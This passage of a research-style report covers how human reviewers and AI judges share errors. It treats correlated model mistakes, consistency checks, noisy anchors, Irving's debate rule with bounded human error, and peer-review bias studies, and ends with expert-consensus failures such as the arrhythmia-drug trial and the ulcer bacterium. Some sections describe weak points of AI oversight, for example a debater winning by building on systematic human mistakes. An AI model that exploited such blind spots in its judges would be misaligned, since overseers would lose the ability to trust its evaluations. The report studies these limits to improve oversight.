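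On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, reversing the rule gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, but it did no better than chance on the other sets of questions. The models' own accuracy on the exam questions was only 5.7 percent, so almost any rule that often contradicted them would have scored well. The reversed rule therefore isn't usable unless a developer knows in advance that the models are usually wrong.

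The same experimenters gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed noticeably more often than chance, although no answer was correct. Their shared errors therefore cannot come only from false facts in their training data, so removing those facts would not make the models independent.

A minority may be correct without being recognizable as such. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. But the majority answer was correct on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of the lone correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and a model that guessed has no reason to predict that the others will be wrong.

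In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyzed the surprisingly popular rule for a limited number of AI models with different levels of accuracy. They proved that the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting as under this rule. They also designed an "inverse" version, which uses the correlations between models' answers and needs no answer key, and it outperformed majority voting in their tests. Their analysis assumes that every model does at least as well as random guessing across the full set of questions. That can be true even if all the models are wrong on one topic, so a better average doesn't show that the inverse version helps advice that contradicts the consensus.

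### Judges who contradict themselves

Contradictions can also reveal errors without an answer key. If a judge accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that 61 is greater than 72, we can tell without any arithmetic that at least one verdict is wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) extended this check to two judges in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They wrote pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, and showed each claim separately to both judges. If both judges accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the "consistency floor", is a minimum for how often both judges accept the same false claim.

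In their example, two judges evaluate 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both judges also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6 percent, which the developer can calculate without knowing any answers. In the other four, the judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these consistent verdicts look exactly like those of two judges who are right.

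The floor can be far below the actual error rate. Suppose that in 84 of the 100 pairs, both judges accept the same claim and at least one of them rejects the other claim. We know that four of these shared verdicts are wrong, but the developer does not. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on any of the 84 pairs would leave every verdict unchanged, so the rate of shared error could be anywhere from 6 to 90 percent. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no tighter limits are possible without further assumptions. Swapping the labels is the yes-or-no counterpart of moving the function h between quality and error.

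They tested 15 open models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, the floor accounted for 71 to 98 percent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. But much of that share came from the models' tendency to say yes too often, which makes them accept both claims. After a correction for that tendency, the share fell to between 30 and 78 percent. On the three harder datasets, typically 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the floor could establish an error rate of only 2 to 11 percent.

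Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The probes made fewer shared errors because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. The probes also contradicted themselves less, partly because their training included both claims in each pair. On the harder datasets, the floor accounted for only 5 to 39 percent of their shared errors. Training judges to be consistent can therefore make a contradiction check less informative without making the judges right.

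A false belief about the subject of the advice tends to produce consistent answers. Evaluators who wrongly believe in price cuts will accept "cutting prices will bring back more customers than raising them" and reject the opposite claim. Both verdicts are wrong, but they don't contradict each other, so the consistency floor (the minimum error implied by contradictions) is zero. Contradiction checks are better at finding careless or confused judging.

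Gorbett and colleagues used labeled examples to train a detector that ranks the claims both probes accept by how likely they are to be false. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one higher about 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64 to 66 percent of the time on new kinds. Guessing would give 50 percent. A developer who wants to find errors on a new topic would therefore need labels for that topic that don't depend on the shared belief.

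### Measuring shared error with external anchors

External anchors can supply such information, but they also have errors. Suppose ten judges have unrelated errors, each with variance 1. The retailer tests the plans in its shops, and chance differences in trade give the measured quality an error that also has variance 1. The developer estimates each judge's error by subtracting the measured quality from the judge's score. When a trial makes a plan look worse than it is, the estimated errors of all ten judges rise by the same amount.

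The judges' estimated errors now correlate at 0.5, although their real errors are unrelated. By the formula for effective panel size, the ten judges seem to be worth only 1.8 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab proved that noise in a single anchor always raises the covariance between every pair of judges by the same amount, just as a shared error would, and leaves their disagreement unchanged.

A second anchor removes the artifact. The developer subtracts the first anchor from one judge's score and the second anchor from another's, then calculates how the two results vary together:

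covariance of (error of judge A − noise 1) and (error of judge B − noise 2) = covariance of the two judges' errors

The noise disappears because each anchor's noise is unrelated to the other's and to the judges' errors. In the example, the estimated correlation would now average zero, which is correct. But if the retailer ran both trials in the same unusually cold month, the weather could affect both anchors and bring back some of the false shared error. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a judge from outside the panel.

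An anchor that contains the judges' bias makes the shared error look too small. Suppose the developer replaces the shop trials with the opinions of two retail consultants. If each consultant's score contains half of the judges' shared error, subtracting that score from the judges' score leaves the other half. The two-anchor calculation then gives only a quarter of the shared error's variance (½ × ½). If the consultants hold the belief as strongly as the judges do, the result is zero.

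Sunkavalli developed a correction that does not require either anchor to be free of the bias. It uses the covariance between two judges (K), between the judges and each anchor (M₁ and M₂), and between the two anchors (P):

variance of true quality = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Suppose true quality has variance 4, the judges' shared error has variance 1, and each anchor contains half of that error. Then K is 5, M₁ and M₂ are both 4.5, and P is 4.25. The formula gives 1/0.25, or 4, which is the correct variance of true quality. Subtracting 4 from K leaves 1, the variance of the shared error. The developer now knows how large the shared error typically is, but not which plans it favors.

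If one of the two anchors contains the shared error at full strength, the fraction becomes zero over zero and the formula gives no answer. A third anchor helps only if at least two of the three are free of this problem. If every consultant in the trade believes in price cuts as firmly as the judges do, the correction fails no matter how many the developer hires.

The formula also assumes that the judges share only one error and that it affects them all equally. Sunkavalli provides tests for some violations, but others are undetectable. For instance, if every AI judge receives the same prompt template, the template can create a second shared error that makes a biased anchor look unbiased. Sunkavalli advises against using the method on such panels. The anchors' bias also can't be determined, no matter how many anchors there are, if the judges and anchors all use rating scales with a few ordered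 steps.

So far the correction has worked only in simulations. Sunkavalli tried the preliminary test on one panel of human raters and one panel of AI judges from six providers. Both panels failed it, so the formula's assumptions did not hold for either.

### When more checking helps

Outside measurements are expensive, so developers also need to decide when another opinion is worth getting. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision for data labels. Its system starts with a label and can accept it, request a review, get a new label, send the question to a final arbitrator or leave it unresolved. Before each step, the system estimates the probability that the label is right and the probability that the reviewers share a bias.

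A small calculation shows why a label's correctness and the reviewers' bias need to be estimated together. Suppose a label has a 70 percent chance of being right, a 10 percent chance of being wrong with reviewers biased in its favor, and a 20 percent chance of being wrong with unbiased reviewers. Reviewers approve the label 90 percent of the time if it is right or if they are biased in its favor, and 30 percent of the time if it is wrong and they are unbiased.

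Ten approvals in a row make the unbiased explanation for a wrong label almost impossible. The approvals were equally likely under the other two explanations, so their odds are still 7 to 1, and the label has an 87.5 percent chance of being right. Further approvals cannot raise this figure. A system that treated the ten reviews as independent would use the average approval rate for wrong labels, 50 percent, and calculate a 99.9 percent chance that the label was right.

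A new label can help if the bias affects it less than it would affect a review of the old label. A reviewer might approve a long answer because it looks thorough, while someone who worked out the answer from scratch would reach a different conclusion. In the retailer's trade, though, a new evaluator would start from the same belief about prices, so only an arbitrator with other evidence could settle the question.

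In simulations where shared bias made reviews unreliable, the system's combined cost of errors and checking was on average 4.65 percent lower than that of a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead lowered the cost by 10.05 percent compared with planning one step. In a test on fact-checking questions, the full system made no labeling errors and cost less than both alternatives. The system is optimal only if the developer already knows how often reviewers are biased and how bias changes their verdicts, and nobody would know either for a mistaken belief that nobody suspects.

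The timing of checks may matter too when AI models learn from one another's conclusions. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) studied a shared record with 16 entries for the same fact, 14 of them wrong at the start. At each ordinary step, a model reads three random entries and overwrites a random entry with the value that seems most plausible. A check instead writes the true value into a random entry.

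If the model always follows the majority of the three entries, the record tends to get worse when most of its entries are wrong and better when most are right. Checks therefore need to bring the share of wrong entries below half before they stop. Nine checks are enough to do this on average, but they lead to full recovery only 52 percent of the time, because some land on entries that are already right and later steps can undo the gains. A 95 percent chance of recovery takes 23 checks. If the developer could choose which entries to check, checking each one once would take 16 checks and always succeed.

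Gupta then ran the process with two small OpenAI models from 2025. Each of the 108 runs had 128 steps, 12 of which were checks. In each run, the checks came all at the beginning, all at the end, or at regular intervals.

| Timing of checks | Wrong at the end, GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong at the end, GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 33.7 percent | 51.4 percent |
| Evenly spread | 59.7 percent | 42.4 percent |
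| Late | 45.5 percent | 30.6 percent |

Neither early nor late checking was reliably better than spreading the checks out. Each combination had only 18 runs, and the confidence intervals, adjusted for four comparisons, all included zero. Late checks also had an advantage because they came just before the final count, so the model had no chance to overwrite them. With GPT-4.1 mini, 11 of the 18 runs with early checks ended with a fully correct record, compared with none of the runs with late checks. The experiment did not establish the best timing, and its design assumes that a check reveals the truth.

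### Debates that allow for human error

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. They break a hard question into smaller ones until they reach questions that people can answer. If people systematically get some of these wrong, a debater can win by building an argument on those mistakes.

In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a debate rule for situations in which people make a limited number of errors and nobody knows where. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace up to a small fraction ε of the human answers with any answers he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors in any fraction ε of the human answers.

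Suppose Alice defends the retailer's price cut, and her argument depends on people's mistaken answer that lower prices bring customers back. If ε is large enough to cover this question, Bob can reverse the answer, and Alice has to find other support for the price cut.

But the rule does less to help advice that contradicts the shared belief. If Alice defends higher prices, people's answers about prices already count against her, and Bob has no reason to change them. She can win only with an argument that avoids the false belief, perhaps one based on questions about service that people judge correctly, and that argument must still hold up after Bob's changes. The rule makes it harder for any claim to win, which guards against accepting bad advice but may leave no way to show that good advice is right.

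Bob could not list in advance every question on which he would reject the human answer, so Irving suggested using a frozen copy of Bob. For each question that comes up, the copy accepts or rejects the human answer, then returns to its original state. The developer can test the copy on sample questions to check that it rejects the human answer on no more than a fraction ε of them.

The result depends on which questions count toward ε. People might be wrong about only 1 percent of the questions they normally face, while skilled debaters steer toward strange questions on which people are usually wrong. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce avoids this mismatch, but the error rate may then be much higher than 1 percent.

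Counting Bob's rejections across a wide range of questions also gives him too much power over any single topic. Questions about retail prices are a tiny fraction of all the questions people answer. If Bob can choose his rejections after hearing the topic, he could reverse every human answer about prices and stay well below ε. Alice could then defend either plan only with a case that didn't depend on those answers.

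Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, objected that experiments cannot establish ε. A developer needs correct answers to measure how often people are wrong, and doesn't have them for many of the questions that matter. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example by giving a team of experts more time. Comparing these answers with people's ordinary ones would give some indication of ε, if the developer knew which questions to sample.

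Comparing quick answers with experts' careful ones would reveal mistakes that come from haste or lack of expertise. But when the experts share the false belief, their careful answers will match the quick ones, and the estimate of ε, the amount of human error, will be too low. Irving also suggested raising ε until the AI system begins to fail at useful work, then lowering it slightly, though he admitted this was not a great option. It measures how much error the system can tolerate, which may be less than people actually make.

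## Experiments on human reviewers and AI judges

The two points that the retailer's evaluators take off advice they disbelieve are a made-up figure for the example. Psychologists have measured the real penalty by giving reviewers papers that are identical except for their conclusions. They assign the versions at random, so a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the conclusion.

### Matched papers with welcome and unwelcome results

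Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, recruited 75 referees from a journal that promoted behavior modification, the use of rewards to change what people do. Critics argued that a child who gets prizes for solving puzzles will lose interest once the prizes stop, and behaviorists almost uniformly denied it. The referees read a short paper about a fictitious experiment on this question. In one version, the rewarded children kept their interest. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the rewarded children lost interest. A third group of referees got the same introduction and methods but no results.

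Sixty-seven referees returned reviews, including two further groups who read ambiguous results. Scores ran from 0 to 6.

| Results in the paper | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed an error in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25 percent |
| None | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36 percent |
| Unwelcome | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71 percent |

The gaps between welcome and unwelcome results in the methods score and the recommendation are large, at about 0.8 standard deviations each, but imprecise. The confidence interval for the methods gap runs from 0.3 to 3.8 points. Papers with welcome results got no better recommendations than papers with no results, so the gap in recommendations came from a penalty on unwelcome results. Papers with ambiguous results did worse still, with recommendations averaging 0.5 or 1.4 depending on the interpretation given.

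The referees disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they expected agreement of 0.72 on their recommendations, but it was 0.30. Their agreement on the methods was 0.03. Hiring more referees would average out this disagreement but leave the gap of about 1.4 points in the recommendations.

Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people what they expected a study to find before they read a report of it. People whose expectations the report confirmed rated its methods more highly and found its results more important and interesting.

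Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) describes two studies, one of advanced graduate students in the sciences and one of researchers who either accepted or doubted extrasensory perception. In both, participants gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their own beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. It was also larger for general verdicts, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. Developers might therefore reduce the bias by asking evaluators narrow questions, although someone still has to combine the answers into a score.

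A study of medical reviewers found a smaller effect. In 2000 Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow sent 398 reviewers one of two versions of a report on treating obesity, which differed only in whether the treatment was orthodox or unconventional. Times Higher Education described the report as methodologically sound but fictitious. In the 141 usable replies, the odds of a favorable rating for importance were three times as high for the orthodox version, with a confidence interval from just above 1 to about 8. On a 100-point scale, the median score was 67 for the orthodox version and 57 for the unconventional one.

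Resch, Ernst and Garrow thought this bias was probably too small to keep good unconventional papers out of journals. It could matter more in training. An editor can accept both conventional and unconventional papers, but a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answer will discard an unconventional answer whenever it is less than ten points better than the conventional one.

In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter about the obesity study, Green asked whether the unconventional treatment had any scientific rationale. If it had none, the reviewers had good reason to doubt that it worked. A similar objection applies to Mahoney's experiment, because its results were also fictitious and neither conclusion could be checked against the truth. Such experiments measure how much a paper's conclusion changes its rating, but not how often that change is a mistake. Using Bayes' rule, Koehler concluded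 that scientists may be justified in giving lower ratings to reports that contradict their beliefs.

The early estimates may also be too high. According to Discover, the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects than a later, preregistered field experiment.

### Closer reading of unwelcome work

A common explanation for these effects, which Edwards (1996) describes, is that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and examine the others closely. A typing error in Mahoney's paper happened to test this. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 referees who read unwelcome results pointed this out, compared with three of the 12 who read welcome results.

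A larger experiment, reported in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), found the same pattern. 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals read a paper on a clinical trial that had either a positive finding or no difference between treatments. They found more errors in the version with no difference, gave its methods lower scores and recommended it less often. But a finding of no difference doesn't necessarily contradict anything the reviewers believed, so the experiment may have measured a preference for positive results.

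Uneven scrutiny is hard to detect by reading the reviews, because every criticism in them may be accurate. The referees who complained about the eight children were right. A developer might likewise find that every criticism of the retailer's contrary plan is accurate, and would still have to look for flaws that nobody mentioned in the conventional plan. The developer could test for uneven scrutiny without knowing which plan is better, by planting the same known error in both and counting how many evaluators catch it in each. A difference between the counts would show that evaluators had read one plan more carefully, but not what score either plan deserved.

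### People checking an AI system's answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how evaluators' beliefs about an AI system affect their ability to catch its mistakes. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Those who only chatted with the model got 69 percent right, while the model alone got 75 percent. Others, who also read arguments that a model had written for each answer, got 73 percent, which was not reliably different from the model's own score.

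The main experiment allowed more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they:

1. estimated the probability that each of the two answers was right;
2. read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and revised their estimate;
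3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The model was right on 75 percent of the questions, so a person who always accepted its answer would have scored 75 percent. The group with the list scored 73 percent and the other group 74 percent. Their research was of some use, because the odds they gave to the model's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. But their confidence in the answer rose even when it was wrong. Many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

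Everyone saw the model's answer before searching, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having an answer in mind from the effect of what people found online. Legal, medical and language experts judged that only 39 percent of the suggested research questions on the model's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 study in which people working with a model had outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants exchanged fewer messages with the model when they answered correctly (4.5 on average) than when they answered incorrectly (5.6). This fits a strategy in which people answer when they know and defer to the AI system when they don't. The strategy works well if people can tell what they know, but an evaluator who follows it will mistake a firmly held false belief for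 knowledge and overrule advice that contradicts it.

The freelancers were not experts and probably had few firm views on surgery or Lojban. Their main shared belief was that the model was usually right, which favored any answer it gave. The retailer's evaluators might share that belief and also believe in price cuts. If an AI system recommended higher prices, the first belief would raise its ratings and the second would lower them. Neither experiment tested which effect would be larger.

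### Expert ratings before and after the work was done

Researchers can seldom compare reviewers' opinions of a proposal with what happens when someone carries it out. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang did so in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, experts in natural language processing had rated research ideas from an AI model as more novel than ideas from human experts. For the new study, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

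Scores for the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

The first reviewers therefore seem to have shared an error that favored the AI-generated ideas. Averaging their scores did not remove it, and exposing it took more than 4,000 hours of work. The second set of scores was still expert opinion, although these experts could see the results of the experiments. We also don't know that a prior belief caused the first error, since the AI-generated ideas may just have sounded better on paper. Those ideas were also not contrary advice in this report's sense, because an idea can be new without contradicting anything experts believe.

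### How often AI models make the same mistake

AI judges would be most useful if their mistakes differed from people's and from one another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It left out correct answers because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

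On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picking among the three wrong options. On a second set, answered by 349 models and usually offering ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picking.

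Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models should agree more often than random picking would predict, and the factors that predict agreement are more informative. On the first set, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the second set, more accurate pairs agreed 5 points more often, a difference similar to that for pairs with the same company or basic design.

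In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If the models had picked at random among the wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 percent across the questions.

Shared mistakes affect the scores when one model judges another without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they approved wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated stronger models. A judge that would get a question wrong marks the right answer as an error, so the stronger model loses credit for it. The judge would also mark down correct advice that contradicts its own mistaken answer.

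Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favor models that resemble them. Their measure of resemblance extends this formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the actual figure is 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5. The extended measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

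Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge other models' written answers to hard questions without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the small model had scored 41 percent and the larger one 51 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

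### Panels of AI judges

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but counted as about two independent judges. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, and the three highest correlations were all between models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

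Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, found a similar loss of independence with seven models, which counted as 2.6. In most of these tests, a vote among the models was less accurate than the best single model:

| Panel and questions | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges, sentence pairs from MNLI | 72.0 percent | 71.8 percent |
| Kohli, nine judges, sentence pairs from SNLI | 77.7 percent | 84.2 percent |
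| Kohli, nine judges, choosing the better explanation | 88.7 percent | 91.2 percent |
| Kohli, nine judges, choosing the better AI answer | 92.7 percent | 95.5 percent |
| Nee and colleagues, seven models, four-option questions | 88.6 percent | 95.3 percent |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models, four-option questions | 84.3 percent | 90.5 percent |

In the Colombian law test, failing models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, so their votes could outnumber the correct ones. If they had split their votes among all three wrong options, a smaller group of correct models could often have won.

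The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since a developer can identify the best model only by scoring all of them against an answer key. But a key for some questions can improve the vote on others. Nee and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its accuracy on other groups of questions, and the weighted vote was right 96.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than the best model. This method would give extra weight to a judge with a good record, but it wouldn't help on a question that every judge gets wrong.

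Developers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing judges from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, which are classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both judges accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With a second type of probe, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

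The reason is that shared mistakes depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but having each judge accept only 15 percent of false claims reduces it to 6.8 percent. A less accurate judge from another model family may therefore make the panel worse, even if it lowers the correlation.

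Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off among recent models. Three leading judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading and five weaker models was equivalent to 3.8, because the two groups shared few errors. But the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the vote of the three leading judges. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

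Giving judges outside information can reduce shared errors more than changing the panel does. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, altered numbers or names in true statements and asked three small models whether the results were true. When a number had changed, all three accepted the same false statement about three times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. When a name had changed, they did so 18 times as often. When the same judges also received a trusted reference text, there was no false statement that all three accepted. This was a best case, because the reference contained the correct fact. For the retailer's contrary plan, the natural references would be the trade's own textbooks, which recommend price cuts.

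### What the shared mistakes consist of

All these measurements depend on an answer key, and errors in the key can make judges appear to share mistakes when they are right. Suppose the key is wrong for 4 percent of pairs of answers, and each judge independently picks the worse answer 4 percent of the time. Each judge will then seem to be about 92 percent accurate, and their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.46, although their real errors are unrelated. That is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for the three leading judges. They also tested their ten weaker judges by randomly changing up to 10 percent of the key's labels, which made little difference to the correlation. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels mattered much less. The test therefore does not show how much of the leading judges' correlation comes from the key.

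The answer key in Kohli's main tests raises a different problem, because it counted as correct whatever most of 100 people had said. The tests could therefore detect only errors that the models did not share with the human majority, but they still found many. In one test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and most people had chosen a different answer for 29 of those. The judges were especially likely to see contradictions where people saw none.

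AI judges make their own errors and share many of them. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was equivalent to four to six independent judges, while the nine models together were equivalent to about two. But this comparison favors people, because the human majority defined the right answers.

Law students and the project's legal team wrote the Colombian law questions, and legal experts reviewed them. Shared errors on these questions also had causes other than false beliefs about Colombian law. All 15 models missed the same five of the 305 multiple-choice questions. In two cases, the right choice was "both" or "none of the above", and models tend to prefer a specific answer. One question referred to a document that the models had not received, another was ambiguous, and the fifth concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

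TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods and one of the five datasets Gorbett and colleagues used, tests more directly whether models repeat human errors. Judging by the models' own answers, corrected for their tendency to say yes, pairs of models both accepted 21.0 percent of its false claims, compared with an average of 13.3 percent across all five datasets. This higher rate may not reflect inherited misconceptions, because the rate was almost as high, 20.7 percent, on a dataset that only asks whether one sentence follows from another. Gorbett and colleagues note that models may accept the same false claims because they share a misconception or because the wording seems familiar to both.

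Even a clear result on TruthfulQA would not settle the retailer's case. TruthfulQA covers popular falsehoods that experts already reject, so a model can learn the corrections from its training text. That text would contain few corrections to a false belief that experts also held.

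## Cases in which nearly all experts were wrong

When experts hold a false belief, someone has to find the truth without relying on their opinion. This happened in four well-documented cases, two from medicine, one from intelligence work and one from theoretical computer science.

### Heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors could suppress these beats with drugs such as encainide and flecainide, so most cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives. This reasoning fails if the beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, or if the drugs also do harm.

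Some evidence already conflicted with this belief. In 1983 Curt Furberg reviewed the existing trials of such drugs and found no reduction in deaths. Supporters could answer that the trials were small and that few had checked whether the drugs suppressed the beats. In 1980 British researchers had tested a related drug, lorcainide, against a placebo in fewer than a hundred patients. Nine patients died on the drug and one on the placebo. The researchers attributed the difference to chance and did not publish the results until 1993, when they presented the trial as an example of publication bias.

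The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in 1987. The common belief that the drugs worked had influenced its design. The investigators planned a one-sided statistical test, designed to detect a reduction in deaths, with harm as a secondary concern. Some cardiologists objected to the trial, arguing that patients on placebo would miss an effective treatment.

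Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient until one suppressed at least 80 percent of the extra heartbeats. The investigators then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo, so the treatment had already succeeded, by the usual standard, for everyone in the comparison. The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, about two years after the trial began. In the final report, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on those two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

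A panel of cardiologists scoring these patients' records would have seen a suppressed arrhythmia and rated the treatment highly. Experience with patients would not have corrected them either. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, and one extra death among people with damaged hearts would not have seemed unusual.

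The result did not fully dispel the belief. The investigators continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, which had not shown the same harm. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died, compared with 3 of 660 who did not get it, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial too.

### Ulcers and the bacterium

Until the 1980s, doctors generally blamed stomach and duodenal ulcers on too much acid, which they linked to stress, smoking and heredity. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, which seemed to confirm the theory, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

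In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in stomach biopsies. Warren and Barry Marshall then examined 100 patients who had come for a gastroscopy. They found the bacteria in 58 of them, including all 13 with a duodenal ulcer.

The popular account, in which the profession ridiculed Marshall for a decade until he drank a culture of the bacteria and proved everyone wrong, is only partly true. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected his abstract for its annual meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. He drank the culture in 1984 and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer, so the experiment didn't settle whether the bacteria cause ulcers.

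Journals and other researchers were more receptive than the legend suggests. *The Lancet* published letters from Warren and Marshall in 1983 and their full paper in 1984, and an international workshop in Brussels heard the findings the same year they were rejected in Australia. Kimball Atwood, a doctor who examined the legend in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004, pointed out that laboratories in many countries soon began looking for the bacteria. He thought the early doubts were reasonable, because the bacteria might simply thrive in damaged tissue rather than cause ulcers, and most infected people never get an ulcer.

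Some doctors had suspected bacteria long before Warren. According to the usual account, they gave up after 1954, when the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding none in biopsies from more than a thousand patients. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann reviewed the medical literature of the preceding decade and concluded in 2021 that researchers had dropped the idea before Palmer's paper appeared. If they are right, the consensus came from a loss of interest in the alternative, which is harder to notice and correct than a single mistaken study.

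John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, fared worse than Marshall. He treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958 on, but he could not get the work published, and a disciplinary committee fined him. He had many satisfied patients but no controlled trial. Promoters of useless cures also have satisfied patients, so the committee could not have told from this evidence that his treatment worked.

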